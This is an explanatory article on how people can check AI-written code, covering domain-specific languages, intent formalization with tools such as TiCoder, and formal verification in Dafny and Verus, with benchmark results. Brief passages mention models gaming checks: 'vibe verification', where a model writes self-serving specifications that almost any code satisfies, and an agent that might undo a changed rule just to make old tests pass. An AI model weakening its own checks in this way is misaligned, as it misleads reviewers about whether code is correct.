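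Al Mazrouei's explanation for the multi-step result is still plausible. In 42% of the failed Python programs, the model had reused a variable name and lost an earlier result, a mistake that Anka's rule about naming results is meant to prevent. But both models were small and already dated when the paper came out, and a stronger model may make this mistake too rarely for the rule to matter.

The paper also argues that Anka leaves a model with fewer decisions. If a pipeline has five steps and Python offers three ways to write each, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible programs, while Anka has one. But those 243 programs all do the same thing. With Anka, the model no longer chooses between equivalent ways of filtering orders, but it still has to choose between `amount > 1000` and `amount >= 1000`. The name `large_orders` could even make the threshold look more authoritative than it is, because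 it puts the manager's word beside a number the model made up.

### Languages that models have rarely seen

Models learn Python from an enormous amount of public code, but most DSLs have very little. *A framework for assessing the capabilities of code generation* (Delgado, Burgueño and Clarisó, 2026) compares models' Python with their code in OCL and Alloy, two languages for stating rules that data must obey, such as a limit of 50 employees per company. Nearly all the Python was well-formed, and at best about 80% of it was correct. The models did worse in both DSLs on both measures. For example, they often invented date functions for OCL and Alloy, which have no built-in dates. Sending faulty code back once for repair raised the share of correct answers by 10 to 20%.

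The study covers 98,397 generated answers, but its four models, of which GPT-4o was the best, were old by March 2026. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels differed from a person's on about a quarter of a sample of 980.

*DSL or Code?* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models turn descriptions of planning problems into either Python or AMPL, a DSL for optimisation. Across more than 11,000 programs, the Python ones were not significantly more likely to be correct. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested scripts for LAMMPS, which simulates the movement of molecules. An automatic check passed 46% of the newer models' scripts, but experts had not confirmed those results, and the paper describes automatic checks as unreliable for this language.

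*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested seven open models on tasks in 18 DSLs, with no examples or documentation. On average, the language's own tools accepted 31% of the programs, but only 12% did what the task required, so more than 60% of the accepted programs were wrong. Some of the checks compare a program's structure with what the task calls for instead of running it, so they may have rejected a few unusual but correct answers.

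The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, compared with 8% for the choice of model. Familiar-looking syntax helped little. The models averaged 42% on Verilog, which describes digital circuits, but did much worse on Verilog-A, which looks similar but describes analogue circuits. For robot behaviour trees, they often wrote valid files but arranged the actions and conditions incorrectly, and fewer than 1% were correct.

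Adding instructions and examples to the prompt raised correctness by only 2.4 percentage points on average. On five of the languages, Zhou and colleagues also gave the models relevant documentation and feedback from the benchmark's checks, which added 16 points. A sales manager has no benchmark to supply that feedback. The study also left out the leading commercial models, so it is weak evidence of how well the best available model would do.

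### Tickloom and errors in domain terms

An agent that can run a compiler can also get feedback from it. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (Joshi, 2026) describes Tickloom, a Java framework for building and testing distributed systems in which several servers hold copies of the same data. Bugs in these systems often depend on the exact order of events, so Joshi made a small DSL for describing test scenarios.

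In one scenario, the clock on a server called Byzantium runs ahead of the clock on another called Athens. Bob writes "B" through Byzantium, and then Alice writes "A" through Athens. The system keeps whichever value has the later timestamp, so a reader sees "B" even though Alice wrote last. In ordinary Java, these events are mixed up with code that starts the servers, advances the clocks and converts text to bytes. In the DSL, Bob's action is a single line:

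```java
s.client(BOB).writes(KEY, "B").expectSuccess();
```

The DSL uses Java's type system to enforce its grammar. Each method returns an object that has only the methods allowed next, so a program that gives an action before choosing a client doesn't compile. Joshi says errors therefore appear in domain terms at the exact step that is wrong, and that an agent can correct them without a person's help. Since the Java compiler produces the messages, they probably report a missing method at that step, and the domain terms come from Joshi's method names.

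The same mechanism would catch a `group` step that came before `from` in the manager's pipeline. It could not catch a scenario or pipeline that is legal but describes the wrong thing.

Joshi concedes that designing and maintaining a DSL takes a lot of work, and that the benefits last only while the language is small enough for a few examples to explain it. Models have also been trained on a lot of Java written in this chained style, so Tickloom doesn't show how well they would work with a new language. A well-designed library with clear names provides much of the benefit without any new syntax. The article reports Joshi's experience and has no measurements.

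It also proposes that teams treat the DSL program as the source of truth and maintain it directly, without recovering the original prompt. That works for changing the program, but an auditor would still want the prompt to see whether the manager or the model chose the threshold.

### When a model designs the language

Models can now create the DSL as well. In *Exploring the use of large language models in domain-specific language development*, Cabot asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a complete language that open-source projects could use to specify how to share out sponsorship money. The model produced the language's concepts, a grammar, a parser and a working graphical editor with poor icons. The concepts were close to what Cabot had in mind, but the model added some attributes that Cabot hadn't asked for.

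An unrequested rule in the interpreter could change results, whereas an unrequested attribute is easy to ignore. Suppose a model writes the interpreter for the manager's language and makes `>` mean "at least". The manager wants orders strictly over 1000, so she reads `filter amount > 1000` and correctly approves it. North's total then comes out wrong, at 2200. Checking the pipeline can't reveal this error, and every other pipeline that uses `>` has it too.

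Someone therefore has to check the interpreter at least as carefully as they would have checked the Python. They only have to do it once for all the programs in the language, which makes thorough testing more practical. Cabot had the model build a second parser with a different tool, and the model revised it until both parsers gave identical results on a couple of examples. Comparing two versions this way can expose mistakes in either one, but not a misunderstanding that they share.

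Cabot also recommends recording who proposed and who approved each change to the language, whether a person or an agent, and suggests not using the model at all in complex, critical domains. Joshi uses models to brainstorm while designing a language, but thinks people need to make the design decisions themselves to understand them.

*Vulcan* (2025) presents Anvil, a DSL in which models write small decision rules for systems software. Every well-formed Anvil program meets a list of safety conditions, so nobody has to check each program for violations. The paper is explicit that this guarantee depends on trusting Anvil's implementation, which is about 3,500 lines long, and the outside C functions that Anvil programs can call. A program can meet every safety condition and still make bad decisions.

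### Whether capable models make special languages unnecessary

Some programmers doubt that DSLs are still worth the trouble. One argues in a post on kirancodes.me that the drawbacks of choosing a DSL have doubled, because its users also give up help from models that don't know the language, and worries that people will stop creating DSLs. Microsoft's *AI Coding Agents and Domain-Specific Languages* (2025) likewise observes that coding agents do best with languages and libraries that appear often in their training data.

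The strongest agents have since become much better at unfamiliar languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six agents on four deliberately strange languages. The agents could try out programs in an interpreter. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 24.7%. A company with access to a strong agent therefore has less reason to avoid a DSL just because it is new.

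Better models also weaken the case for DSLs, because a language designed to prevent mistakes helps less when the model rarely makes them in Python. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that by September 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, had reached 97%. Anka's advantage came from tests on a model that failed four out of ten short pipelines in Python, and that failure rate is no longer a useful guide to what the best models can do.

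The argument about reading and tracing still holds. A capable model could write the report in Python and summarise it for the manager as four pipeline steps, but the summary might not match the code. When the pipeline itself is the program, the manager reads the same text that the compiler translates. The language also limits what can go wrong, since a pipeline that can only filter and total tables can't delete a file or email the orders to someone.

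This benefit depends on the agent working in the DSL. In Brainfuck, one of the strange languages, the best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 problems to solving 29, and Opus went from 64 to 27. One of the generated programs was 24,500 bytes long, and anyone who wanted to understand it would have needed the Python generator. If an agent wrote a company's pipelines this way, the reason for a particular filter might be in a Python file that nobody kept.

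A pipeline as simple as the manager's shouldn't need a generator, and it may not need a new language either. SQL can express it in four lines, and Joshi counts SQL among the DSLs that models write well.

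## Turning a request into a specification that can be checked

In each version of the manager's program so far, a model set the meaning of "large", and the manager had to notice that choice in the code. With a specification, the manager can check the stated rule instead. If the specification requires the program to count only sales over 1000, the manager can confirm or correct that rule, and a machine can then check any program against it.

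Few managers would write a specification themselves. Lahiri proposes *intent formalization*, in which a tool, usually a language model, translates what the user means into specifications. The translation can contain the same wrong guess about what the user means as the code does, and only the user can recognise it. Users won't answer many questions, so the methods below differ mainly in what the user has to look at.

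### From tests to complete specifications

Lahiri describes four levels of specification, which cover more and more of a program's behaviour. For the manager's program, they could look like this:

| Level | Example | What a tool does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The five orders on file give 1200 for North and 2000 for South | Runs the program on those orders |
| Code contract | Every total is over 1000 | Checks the totals each time the program runs |
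| Logical contract | For any list of orders, each region's total is the sum of its sales over 1000 | Tries to prove this for every list in advance |
| DSL program | The four-line pipeline | Generates the code from it |

The code contract would catch a program that subtracts refunds, because North's total would be −300. It would miss one that counts orders of exactly 1000 and reports 2200. The test would catch both, but it would also pass a program that returns 1200 and 2000 for any set of orders.

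Programmers can use tests and code contracts in any ordinary programming language. Logical contracts need a language with a verifier, such as Dafny or Verus. Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests at the points where a request is ambiguous, then adding stronger specifications where mistakes would be serious. This approach differs from *autoformalization*, which translates a complete text into logic. The manager's request is incomplete, so even a perfect translation would leave "large" undefined.

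Models can write useful contracts. Lahiri cites an experiment in which postconditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's behavior as it runs, had missed some of these bugs. Daikon can use only what the existing code does, while a model can also use the description of what the code is for.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

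Lahiri's request to remove duplicates could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. For a user who wants [1, 3, 4], Lahiri offers a postcondition equivalent to this:

```python
# Keep only numbers that occur once in the input
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
# Leave out none of those numbers
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The typical model-written program returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. This breaks the first rule because 2 occurs twice in the input, so one run on this list exposes the misreading. If the user had wanted one copy of each number, the postcondition would be wrong instead of the program.

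The postcondition also allows a program to add duplicates. It accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because 1, 3 and 4 each occur once in the input and none of them is missing from the result. Adding the requirement `len(result) == len(set(result))` would prevent this. The postcondition would still accept [4, 3, 1], and only the user knows whether the order matters.

### Measuring a specification against tests

A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects wrong ones. (For the grammar checker GreatGramma, the two words work the other way round.) Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both properties against a set of tests *T*, each with an input *i* and an expected output *o*:

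$$\varphi\ \text{is sound for}\ T\iff \varphi(i,o)\ \text{holds for every}\ (i,o)\in T$$

$$\text{completeness}(\varphi)=\frac{|\{(i,o')\in M:\ \varphi(i,o')\ \text{does not hold}\}|}{|M|}$$

Here φ(*i*, *o*) means that the specification accepts output *o* for input *i*. The set *M* contains the same inputs with altered outputs *o′*. Neither measurement involves a program, so a team can judge a specification before anyone writes code.

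Suppose the only test for removing duplicates expects [1, 3, 4], and the altered outputs are [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3] and [1, 1, 3, 4]. The postcondition accepts the expected output, so it is sound for this test. It rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3] but accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], so its completeness is 2/3. The score depends on which altered outputs are tried, and would have been 1 if [1, 1, 3, 4] had been left out.

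Lahiri applied it to Dafny specifications for short programming problems, many of them written by GPT-4. One problem asks for the elements that two arrays have in common. For arrays *a* and *b* and a result *r*, GPT-4's specification amounts to two rules:

$$\forall x:\ x\in r\Rightarrow(x\in a\wedge x\in b)$$

$$\forall i<j:\ r_i\neq r_j$$

The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and the result to have no duplicates. Human reviewers labelled it "strong", the best of their three labels.

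One of the tests has the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], and expects [4, 5]. The specification accepts that output and rejects [6], which is not in the second array. But it also accepts [4] alone and [5] alone, although each leaves out a shared element. Its completeness score was 0.6, the score for rejecting three of five altered outputs. An empty list has no elements that could break either rule, so the specification accepts it for any two arrays, and a verifier would approve a program that always returned an empty list.

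Changing the implication to an equivalence repairs it:

$$\forall x:\ x\in r\Leftrightarrow(x\in a\wedge x\in b)$$

An element must now be in the result whenever it is in both arrays. The result [4] fails because 5 is missing, and the empty list passes only if the arrays share no elements. In Dafny, the repair replaces `==>` with `<==>`, a change about as easy to overlook as replacing `>` with `>=`.

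Lahiri could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. The exceptions included at least two more specifications weaker than labelled. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so any large enough number would satisfy it.

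The soundness check also failed for three specifications labelled strong, because people had made mistakes when copying the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. A failed check shows that a specification and a test conflict, but someone still has to work out which is wrong. For the duplicates problem, the specification was wrong, because GPT-4 had required one copy of each number to be kept, while the tests required every copy of a repeated number to be removed.

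All these tests came with the problems. Nobody has given the manager's company any tests, so a tool would have to get them from the manager.

### Asking the user where programs disagree

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, gets tests from the user by asking about cases in which possible programs give different answers:

1. A language model writes several programs for the request, along with some candidate tests.
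2. TiCoder runs the programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ.
3. It shows the user a test with one of those inputs and a possible output, and the user answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef".
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then chooses another test.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, describes one prompt for requesting tests, which contains the function's description and heading, with only the placeholder `pass` where the code would go. Because the prompt includes no finished program, the model can't simply copy a program's behaviour into its tests. It can still misinterpret the request. In the paper's example, two of the three suggested tests contradict what the user wants.

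Suppose the model has written the three programs that fit the manager's request. They disagree on these inputs:

| Orders in North | Over 1000, refunds dropped | At least 1000, refunds dropped | Over 1000, refunds subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sale of 1000 | No total | 1000 | No total |
| A sale of 1200 and a refund of 1500 | 1200 | 1200 | −300 |

TiCoder might first ask whether a single sale of 1000 should give North a total of 1000. If the manager answers "No", TiCoder eliminates the program that accepts orders of exactly 1000. It might then ask whether the sale and refund should give 1200. A "Yes" eliminates the program that subtracts refunds and leaves one program. The manager answers both questions without reading any code, and the answers become tests that the company can run on later versions. These tests are also trace links, because they connect the program's behaviour to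 a person's decision.

Lahiri gives a similar example for the common-elements problem. TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. If the user had said yes, even the repaired Dafny specification would have been unsound, because it forbids repeats.

TiCoder cannot generate a question about an assumption that all the programs share. The manager may want a region with no large orders to appear with a total of zero, but all three programs leave such a region out, so the manager is never asked about it. Generating more varied programs makes this less likely, but Lahiri notes that doing so takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code and for tasks that span several functions.

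*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 professional developers who had to judge AI-generated Python. The share of correct judgements rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. Participants also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. The group was small, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

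The tasks came from programming benchmarks, so each had a correct answer settled in advance, and TiCoder helped developers recognise whether code gave that answer. The manager, by contrast, may not have decided about orders of exactly 1000 before being asked, and could answer carelessly. The models of 2024 also made more mistakes than current ones, so developers today might have fewer errors to catch on tasks this short.

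### Generating parsers from Internet standards

If a specification is complete enough, a compiler can generate the program from it. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and Lahiri, 2024) does this for parsers, the code that reads incoming data and interprets each part. Engineers usually write parsers by hand from RFCs, the documents that define Internet standards. A network message might begin with a number giving its length. If a parser written in C uses that number without checking it, an attacker can send a false length and make the program read memory it shouldn't.

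3DGen uses AI agents to translate an RFC, along with any example messages, into a DSL called 3D. A program in 3D describes which messages are valid and how they are laid out. An existing compiler, EverParse, then generates the parser from this description, so the agents don't write it themselves. The generated C or Rust code provably follows the description and uses memory safely.

The proof starts from the 3D description, so it can't show whether the agents misread the RFC. For example, an RFC might leave it unclear whether a message's stated length includes the length field, and the agents could choose the wrong reading. 3DGen therefore analyses the description to create test messages, and compares the description's verdicts on them with those of an external oracle, an independent source of right answers. It can also create messages that distinguish two plausible descriptions, much as TiCoder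 looks for inputs on which programs give different outputs. If a test fails, the agents revise the description and try again.

Fakhoury and colleagues produced verified parsers for 20 formats this way, including, according to Lahiri, formats from DNS, which looks up Internet addresses, and QUIC, which carries much web traffic. They credit the DSL for much of this, because 3D is restricted enough for a tool to analyse automatically. Network standards also suit this method unusually well, because the intent is already written down in detail and something other than the user can supply right answers, whereas only the manager can supply them for the regional totals.

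### Astrogator's formal queries

A program in a DSL may be too technical for users to check, even if tools can analyse it. Ansible, for example, is a DSL for setting up computers, with programs that install software, copy files and create user accounts. To install the numpy library on Debian, a version of Linux, an Ansible program has to use the package name `python3-numpy`. Someone who doesn't know this could easily approve a program with the wrong name.

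Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a system called Astrogator that adds a simpler language above Ansible. The user reads and approves a *formal query*, and Astrogator checks the Ansible code against it. For a request to move a file, the query could be:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
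```

The word "remote" specifies where the file starts, which the request leaves open. Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and sets up others, so the file could start on the controller or on a computer being set up. Queries don't contain the package names that each operating system uses. The user reads "numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the name for each system.

Councilman and colleagues describe intent as a set *U* of all the programs the user would accept. Only the user can tell which programs belong to it. A formal query *s* also defines a set of programs, written ⟦*s*⟧, and a good query includes everything in *U*:

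$$\mathcal{U}\subseteq[\![s]\!]$$

If the query is good, a program that fails it is wrong, but one that satisfies it may still be unacceptable because of a choice the query doesn't mention, such as who owns a new file. Astrogator can list these choices so the user can judge them.

It checks a program in four steps:

1. It translates the query into the State Calculus, a small language for describing how a program reads and changes a computer.
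2. It translates the Ansible program into the same language, using hand-written descriptions of Ansible's operations.
3. It runs both symbolically, with placeholders for facts that vary between computers, and records what each one changes and what it assumes beforehand.
4. It accepts the program if it makes every change in the query. The program may also make other changes or rely on other assumptions, which Astrogator collects.

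Comparing the changes a program makes is safer than comparing the computer's final state. With only the final state to compare, a program that just checks for an existing file could pass for one that creates it.

The researchers had six language models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, then ran the programs on test machines to find out which were correct. Only 334 were, which left 926 faulty programs to check. Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Most of the models were small, and the largest was a version of GPT-4, so their low success rate is weak evidence about current models.

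Its mistakes were not spread evenly. One task was to copy a file from one place to another, meaning within the remote computer. All 60 programs for this task were wrong, and Astrogator accepted 49 of them. That is most of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted in the whole experiment. Leaving that task out gives a different picture:

| Measure | All 21 tasks | Without the copying task |
|---|---|---|
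| Correct programs accepted | 277 of 334 (83%) | 277 of 334 (83%) |
| Incorrect programs rejected | 856 of 926 (92%) | 845 of 866 (98%) |
| Accepted programs that were correct | 277 of 347 (80%) | 277 of 298 (93%) |

In the study's worst failure, the models misread the request as one to copy the file from the controller. Astrogator accepted such programs because they would give the right result if the controller happened to hold a file with the right contents. It listed this assumption in its output and relied on a user to reject it if it was wrong, but the experiment had no user reviewing the output and counted every program that satisfied the query as accepted.

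Seven other programs that passed did more than the query asked. Some overwrote a file they should have created only if it didn't exist, and others restarted the computer even when it wasn't necessary. Astrogator also rejected some correct programs because its knowledge base holds just one answer to each question. To set an environment variable, it expected the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well.

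Councilman and colleagues wrote all the queries by hand. They expect language models to be able to write them from requests, but the experiment tested neither this nor whether users would notice a wrong query.

### Approving the intent before the code

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (November 2026) presents a prototype for teams whose agents write ordinary Rust. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed it with Microsoft Research. In proof-driven development (PDD), the team spends more time agreeing on what the software should do, and a verifier takes over most of the line-by-line checking.

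The work begins in Chopin, an environment where people and agents plan in a shared document. PDD Kit reads the existing code and gives the team questions on *decision cards*. For the regional totals, one question could be whether an order of exactly 1000 counts as large. PDD Kit records the answers in an *intent artifact*, a document that connects the team's intent to the formal specification. Two reviewers must approve the plan before PDD Kit turns what it can into `ensures` clauses in Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to Rust.

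An agent writes the code, and Verus tries to prove that it satisfies the clauses for every input. Tests cover code that can't be proved, such as a cryptography library from another company. A language model also checks for gaps, and any it finds go back to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the team has to make a new decision. The finished pull request records how PDD Kit checked each result, so a reviewer can see whether it was proved or tested.

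GitHub Next's diagram of the process uses the rule "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is the credential a user receives when logging in. In simplified Verus, invented here, it might become:

```rust
fn issue_token(account: &Account) -> (token: Token)
    ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
```

This is an implication, like the first rule of the common-elements specification, and it has the same gap. Login code that never gives anyone an admin token would satisfy it but lock out the administrators. The clause accurately translates the English sentence, so the team would have to notice that the sentence itself covers only half of what they want. A good decision card would include the question "Should every admin account get an admin token?"

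GitHub Next uses the term "vibe verification" for asking a model to specify and prove its own code, because the model tends to choose rules that almost any code would satisfy. Human approval makes this less likely, but a reviewer who has approved a sentence in plain English may be unable to tell whether the Verus clause means the same thing. Astrogator avoids this problem by checking code against the text that the user approved, but it needs a new query language for every field.

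The published evidence for PDD Kit is a single trial. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Microsoft Research post, says the team verified the login code of a demonstration pet shop. The process uncovered existing bugs, and the developer reviewed only the intent, without reading the generated code line by line. The result may not hold for large products, because the trial covered one component of a demonstration shop and login code has unusually clear rules.

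Reviewing the intent can also be a lot of work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app. A computer checks the roughly 6.5 million lines of proofs, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs depend on. Lahiri suggests shortening such reviews with *class invariants*, rules that must always hold for a whole component. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

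### Intent that people discover while building

All of these methods assume that someone can say what the program should do before it exists. Unmesh Joshi, the creator of Tickloom, doubts that this is possible for large systems. In *Conversation* (Joshi and Fowler, 2025), he calls this problem "Upfront Specification Impossibility" and describes a first specification as at best a hypothesis. In his experience, programmers make many decisions only as they write the code, such as what to name things and which part of the program should do what. Reviewing code that a model has already written doesn't force them to think those decisions through.

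Much of this concerns the design of the code, which a specification can leave open. The common-elements rules don't mention loops or variable names, and the manager doesn't care how many functions the report has. But *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* extends the argument to constraints and edge cases, which affect what users get. The manager may not think about exchanges until one turns up in the data and the program ignores it.

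One programmer argues on the blog *Haskell for all* that specifications don't save any work either, because a text precise enough to generate code from takes as much careful labour as the code. The programmer asked a coding agent to build OpenAI's Symphony from its published specification and reports that this doesn't work reliably. That specification is a text document for agents to interpret, closer to a very long request than to anything a verifier could check. The point about labour is fair for the regional totals, where a full logical contract would be about as long as the Python function, but it is weaker for tasks whose result is easy to describe and hard to compute.

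Joshi concludes only that people must expect to revise their specifications. Lahiri's approach allows for this, since a specification can begin as two approved tests and grow when someone finds a new case. TiCoder's questions may even help people find such cases sooner, because a question about a sale of exactly 1000 makes the manager consider a case that the request left out. Joshi's objection is more serious for a team that treats its first approved document as final.

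Lahiri lists changes to existing software among the unsolved problems, because a new request has to fit with all the specifications already in force. Suppose the manager decides next year that refunds should reduce the totals after all. The approved test, with its expected total of 1200 for North, would then be wrong, and a correct program would fail it. An agent told to make every test pass might restore the old behaviour. To prevent that, someone would have to retire the test and record that the manager changed the rule.

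## What a machine-checked proof says about generated code

Once the manager has approved a rule, a verifier can try to prove that a program follows it for every possible list of orders, not just those in the tests. Language models now write such proofs along with the programs. What an auditor can conclude from a proof depends on what the verifier proved, which is often less than "verified" suggests.

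### How a verifier works

Finding the largest number in a list makes a small example. In Dafny, the program and its specification could look like this:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> nums[k] <= m
  ensures m in nums
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= m
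    invariant m in nums
  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line permits only lists with at least one number (`|nums|` is the length of the list). The `ensures` lines are the postconditions. No number in the list may be larger than the result, and the result must be in the list. The program keeps the largest number so far in `m`. For the list 5, 3, 7, `m` starts at 5, stays at 5 and becomes 7.

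Dafny doesn't run the program to check this. It turns the code and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called Z3, which searches for values that make a formula true. Loops need special treatment because they can repeat any number of times. Dafny relies on *invariants*, statements that must be true before and after every pass through the loop, and checks three things:

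1. The invariants are true when the loop starts. At that point the program has looked at only the first number, and `m` equals it.
2. If the invariants are true before a pass, they are still true after it.
3. When the loop ends, the invariants imply the postconditions. The loop ends when `i` reaches the length of the list, so the second invariant then covers every number.

Step 2 has a case for each path through the `if`. When the next number *a<sub>i</sub>* is larger than *m*, the program copies it into `m`, and Dafny has to prove that no number so far is larger than the new value:

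$$\bigl(\forall k<i:\ a_k\le m\bigr)\ \wedge\ a_i>m\ \Rightarrow\ \forall k\le i:\ a_k\le a_i$$

To prove this, Dafny uses Z3 to search for a counterexample, a set of values that makes the left side true and the right side false. In a counterexample, some *a<sub>k</sub>* would have to be larger than *a<sub>i</sub>*. But *a<sub>i</sub>* isn't larger than itself, and every earlier number is at most *m*, which is smaller than *a<sub>i</sub>*. No counterexample exists, so the formula is true for all lists. If the code had `<` where it should have `>`, Z3 could find a counterexample with the list 5, 3, 7, where the program would replace 5 with 3.

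Z3 sometimes stops without an answer, and a correct program can also fail verification because its invariants are too weak. Someone then has to add invariants or hints until the proof succeeds. This used to take experts a lot of time, but language models have made it much faster.

### What the proof depends on

A proof about `Max` depends on several things that Dafny doesn't check. The postconditions must state what people want, and Dafny's model of the machine must be accurate. For example, Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, while integers in many languages overflow. Companies rarely run Dafny itself, so a translator has to turn the program into Python or Rust without changing its meaning, and few translators come with a proof like CompCert's.

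A team can avoid trusting a compiler by proving the compiled program correct rather than its source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a whole Linux process running a program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Such a proof depends on a correct description of the processor's instructions, which Leip says is notably harder to write for x86 than for simpler designs.

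The verification tool can also be wrong. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python programs to control a steel mill, which thins a hot slab in several passes. For each pass, a program chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers built an audit tool that translates these programs into formulas for Z3, and ran it on 174 programs.

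One rule required a program to thin a thicker slab by at least as much as a thinner one. The tool reported a proof of this for 63 programs, including the best one. But that program would thin a 7.00 mm slab by 2.0 mm and a 7.05 mm slab by only 0.7 mm. The tool couldn't translate the function that chose the amount, so it kept the variable's earlier value, 0, and proved only that 0 doesn't get smaller as the slab gets thicker.

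The tool also reported that it had proved another rule, about waiting times, for all 174 programs, but it had only compared a fixed formula with itself. After the researchers corrected it, the tool proved the waiting rule for 98 programs and the thickness rule for none. It now uses random tests for the cases it can't translate. These tests found 13 programs that break the thickness rule but missed the violation in the best program. Siboni and colleagues conclude that tools for verifying generated code need their own tests.

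Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq) reduce this risk by requiring a complete proof, which a small program checks step by step. A model can write the proof in any way, because a proof with a mistake in it will fail the check. People then have to trust the checker, and checkers have bugs too. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and compares it with an older one by *fuzzing*, or running software on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. Keel, which has its own correctness proof, never crashed or hung on about 64 million altered proofs. The same inputs exposed at least five bugs in the older checker, two of which no other method had found.

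### Three meanings of "verified"

Even a flawless tool proves only that the code meets the given specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who report a single "verified" percentage mix up three properties. Their example also involves finding the largest number in a list, with a separate specification file that defines a correct maximum.

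| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier acceptance | Does the verifier accept the program? | An invariant is missing, so Dafny can't complete the proof |
| Reference to the specification | Does a postcondition use a definition from the specification? | The file defines the maximum correctly, but no `ensures` line mentions that definition |
| Fidelity to the requirement | Does the specification capture what the user wanted? | The definition accepts any result of 0 or more |

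With the faulty definition in the last row, a program could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and Dafny would accept it.

To measure the second property, Vempaty and colleagues wrote a check that reads the program's syntax tree in under ten milliseconds. A method with postconditions *E*<sub>1</sub> to *E<sub>n</sub>* passes if

$$n\ge 1\ \wedge\ \exists i\ \exists p\in \text{Preds}(S):\ p\in \text{Ids}(E_i)$$

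Here Preds(*S*) is the set of predicates and functions that the specification *S* defines, and Ids(*E<sub>i</sub>*) is the set of names in postcondition *E<sub>i</sub>*. At least one postcondition must mention a predicate or function from the specification.

They applied the check to a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a translator converts it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks. The percentages in the last two rows are out of the programs that Dafny accepted.

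| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Have any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny still proved something about the programs without postconditions, such as that they always finish, but it proved no general rule about their results. The programs came with example inputs and expected outputs, which Dafny assumes to be right during verification and checks only when the program runs.

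The figures are low because the prompt, copied from Li and colleagues, never asked for postconditions, and its worked example had none. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way researchers summarise such pipelines rather than the pipeline itself. They also stress that a proof can be meaningful even if its postconditions don't refer to a named definition. The `Max` method above would fail their check because its postconditions define the maximum in full without using one. A postcondition that refers to a definition that is always true would pass. The 1.9% therefore doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs. The 5.3% is more informative, since a program without any postcondition has no stated result to prove.

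Test results from the same experiment show that programs Dafny accepts can still be wrong. On HumanEval+, which adds tests to the same problems, 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed. Dafny had rejected only 15 programs, so it had accepted at least 355 that gave a wrong answer or otherwise failed.

Programs with a postcondition passed tests less often than those without, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points depending on the benchmark. The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, so this gap doesn't show that writing specifications makes code worse.

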